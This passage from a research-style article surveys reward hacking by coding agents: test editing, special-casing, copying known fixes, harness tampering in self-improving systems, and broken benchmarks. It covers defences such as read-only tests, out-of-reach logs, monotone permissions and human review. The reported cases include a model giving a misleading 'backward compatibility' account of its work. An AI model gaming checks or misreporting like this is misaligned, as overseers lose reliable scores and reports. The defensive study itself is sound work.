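Counting cheating runs as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more, so a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially.

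METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

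METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model seemed to cheat much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. The same concern applies to a harness loop that rejects only the cheating it detects, because subtler cheating can still get through.

### Tampering in self-improving systems

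In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for tampering in the published records of five systems. Four revise agents or their workflows over many iterations. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that changes its working files but not its own harness. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive model, examined the changes in each iteration.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average findings still present in the final best agent |
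|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some changes from the first ten iterations survived selection and were still in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

The percentages are uncertain because Luna makes errors. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Correcting for the missed tampering would raise the rates, but correcting for false alarms could lower them a lot, because one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration has ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48%. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, though, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled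 tampering.

The audit's definition also covers incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version of an agent, whatever the motive and whether or not the score rose. The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore doesn't mean that 63% of its iterations inflated its score.

### Keeping the verifier and logs out of reach

Shah and Kathrotia's one rule for defence is that a harness that can change must never control its own grader, logs or permissions. They recommend storing grading scripts, tests and logs outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't write to them. Logs need this protection because researchers have found that agents can alter logs stored on the machines they run on.

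Ghosh's system is a working example of this separation. The agent works in a sandbox with no network connection. The host computer, which the agent can't reach, signs a record of every tool call. When the agent finishes, the system stops the sandbox, copies out the files and runs the tests on the copy in a new sandbox. By then the agent is no longer running, so it can't interfere with the result.

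There is fairly direct evidence that making tests read-only prevents agents from tampering with them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, agents could no longer pass by editing tests, and they kept their performance on the original tasks. The restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on such edits, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases to pass the tests.

The evidence for protected logs is weaker. In Ghosh's tests, a model judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the signed record caught 27. Ghosh had expected the rules to catch cheats that the judge would miss. The judge did equally well when it read only the agent's final report. In a separate trial of 40 runs, Sonnet never touched its own transcript, so there was no tampering for a secure log to prevent. Ghosh concludes that the record can give a judge evidence but can't replace the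 judge.

A model judge may also do worse on larger projects. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop a database tool from using outdated option names, but the changed test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote incorrect code that passed the test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation. It's unclear whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

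### Hiding the tests and the answers

Hiding the tests reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, because the agent could not see what it was supposed to match. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, since agents use tests to understand a problem and find their mistakes. A compromise is to give the agent some tests and keep others hidden for the final decision.

Hidden tests may add less when the purpose is to detect cheating after the fact. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with a model judge on LiveCodeBench problems. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests improved detection only minimally. This is consistent with the ImpossibleBench result, because hiding the tests there removed the opportunity to cheat, whereas the agent in *EvilGenie* could still see some tests and exploit them.

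An agent that can look up the solution can pass even hidden tests. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, where the developers' fix is often available online or in the project's history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared an ordinary harness with a strict one that blocked access to known fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 91.2% with the ordinary harness and 82.0% with the strict one. This is the company's own measurement, and the restrictions could have caused some of the drop by interfering with legitimate work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from projects' histories.

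### No wider permissions through self-edits

An agent that edits its own harness could give itself access to more files or to the network, perhaps for a good reason such as installing a missing library. Shah and Kathrotia propose that a modified harness should never have broader access than the version it came from. If Pₙ is the set of permissions after n edits, the rule is

Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀.

The agent can't exceed the permissions a person gave it at the start, however many edits it makes. The operating system has to enforce this limit, because the agent can ignore or edit an instruction in the harness.

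*ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, provides evidence that instructions alone don't prevent cheating. In one experiment, the agents had internet access and a prompt that prohibited cheating. Nine model judges reviewed each run, and a majority reported a violation on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models. Most violations were lookups of the original source code. The judges were also unreliable, so the benchmark blocks internet access by default instead of relying on detection.

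That experiment supports fixed limits on access in general, but Shah and Kathrotia don't test their rule for self-edits separately. The rule also has a drawback, because an agent that needs a new permission has to wait for a person.

### When the outside check is wrong

An independent check can be secure and still give the wrong result. OpenAI audited the two benchmarks behind many of the results on coding agents and withdrew its support for both.

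OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The review covered only difficult tasks, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

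Some tests were too narrow. One task asked for a tool to include Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. Other tests were too wide. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the developers had fixed at the same time.

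The audit also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one task, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but that was missing from the description, and the software release that introduced it.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

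The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Such a pass might reflect an incomplete fix, a lucky guess or a memorised answer, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

A harness loop can learn these faults. Suppose 30% of its tasks are broken. One edit raises the success rate on the sound tasks by 2 points, and another raises it on the broken tasks by 10 points. The first adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points to the total score and the second adds 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the loop selects the second. In the type-hint example, the second edit could be an instruction in the agent's memory to name the function `get_annotation`. If the tests check too little, the edit could be an instruction to stop sooner, which saves tokens without lowering the score.

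Running each task more often doesn't help, because the test is wrong in the same way every time. Putting the verifier where the agent can't change it doesn't help either, and it prevents the agent from correcting a wrong test.

Training an agent on many tasks with broken tests would favour cheating. A broken benchmark test can contradict its task description, as the changed tests in ImpossibleBench do. An agent that reports the contradiction and stops gets a zero, while one that adds a special case to pass the test gets full marks.

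### Human approval and its cost

One remedy is to let the agent report a bad test without penalty. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while performance on the original tasks fell only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. Someone then has to read the reports, and the agent would soon learn to stop making them if the loop scored every such request as a failure.

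A person can also approve changes before they become part of the harness. The audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao supports requiring approval at this point, because a bad edit can persist through dozens of later versions, while a bad run affects only one task. However, neither that audit nor the other studies above compared loops with and without human approval, so it is unknown how much approval would improve the harness.

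Human review is expensive and still misses errors. In 2024, three experts checked each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified (about 5,100 reviews) and still let at least 82 faulty tasks through. The later audit needed at least six engineers for each of its 138 tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks (1,430 reviews). But the cost per use is small because a benchmark serves thousands of experiments, and OpenAI also uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

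The same reasoning applies to a harness. If q is the chance that an edit is harmful, d the chance that a reviewer notices, L the damage the edit would do and c the cost of the review, then the review is worth its cost when

q × d × L > c.

Suppose 5% of edits are harmful, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and a review costs $50. The review pays for itself if a harmful edit would do more than about $1,430 of damage. If the harness will run 2,000 more tasks, that threshold is about 71 cents of damage per task. For a single run that someone will check anyway, the review would usually be a waste of money.

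A model can reduce the number of edits a developer has to read. If ten of 100 edits tamper with the check, a model with the rates measured for Luna would flag seven or eight of the ten and about six of the 90 harmless ones. The developer would read 13 or 14 edits instead of 100, but would miss two or three bad ones unless they also read a sample of the rest.

The result of a review also depends on what the reviewer looks at. A developer who reads the calendar agent's changes would quickly see that it had altered the expected time in a test. But the original edit to `to_local` looks reasonable, and the developer would have to export a file to discover that it fixed nothing.
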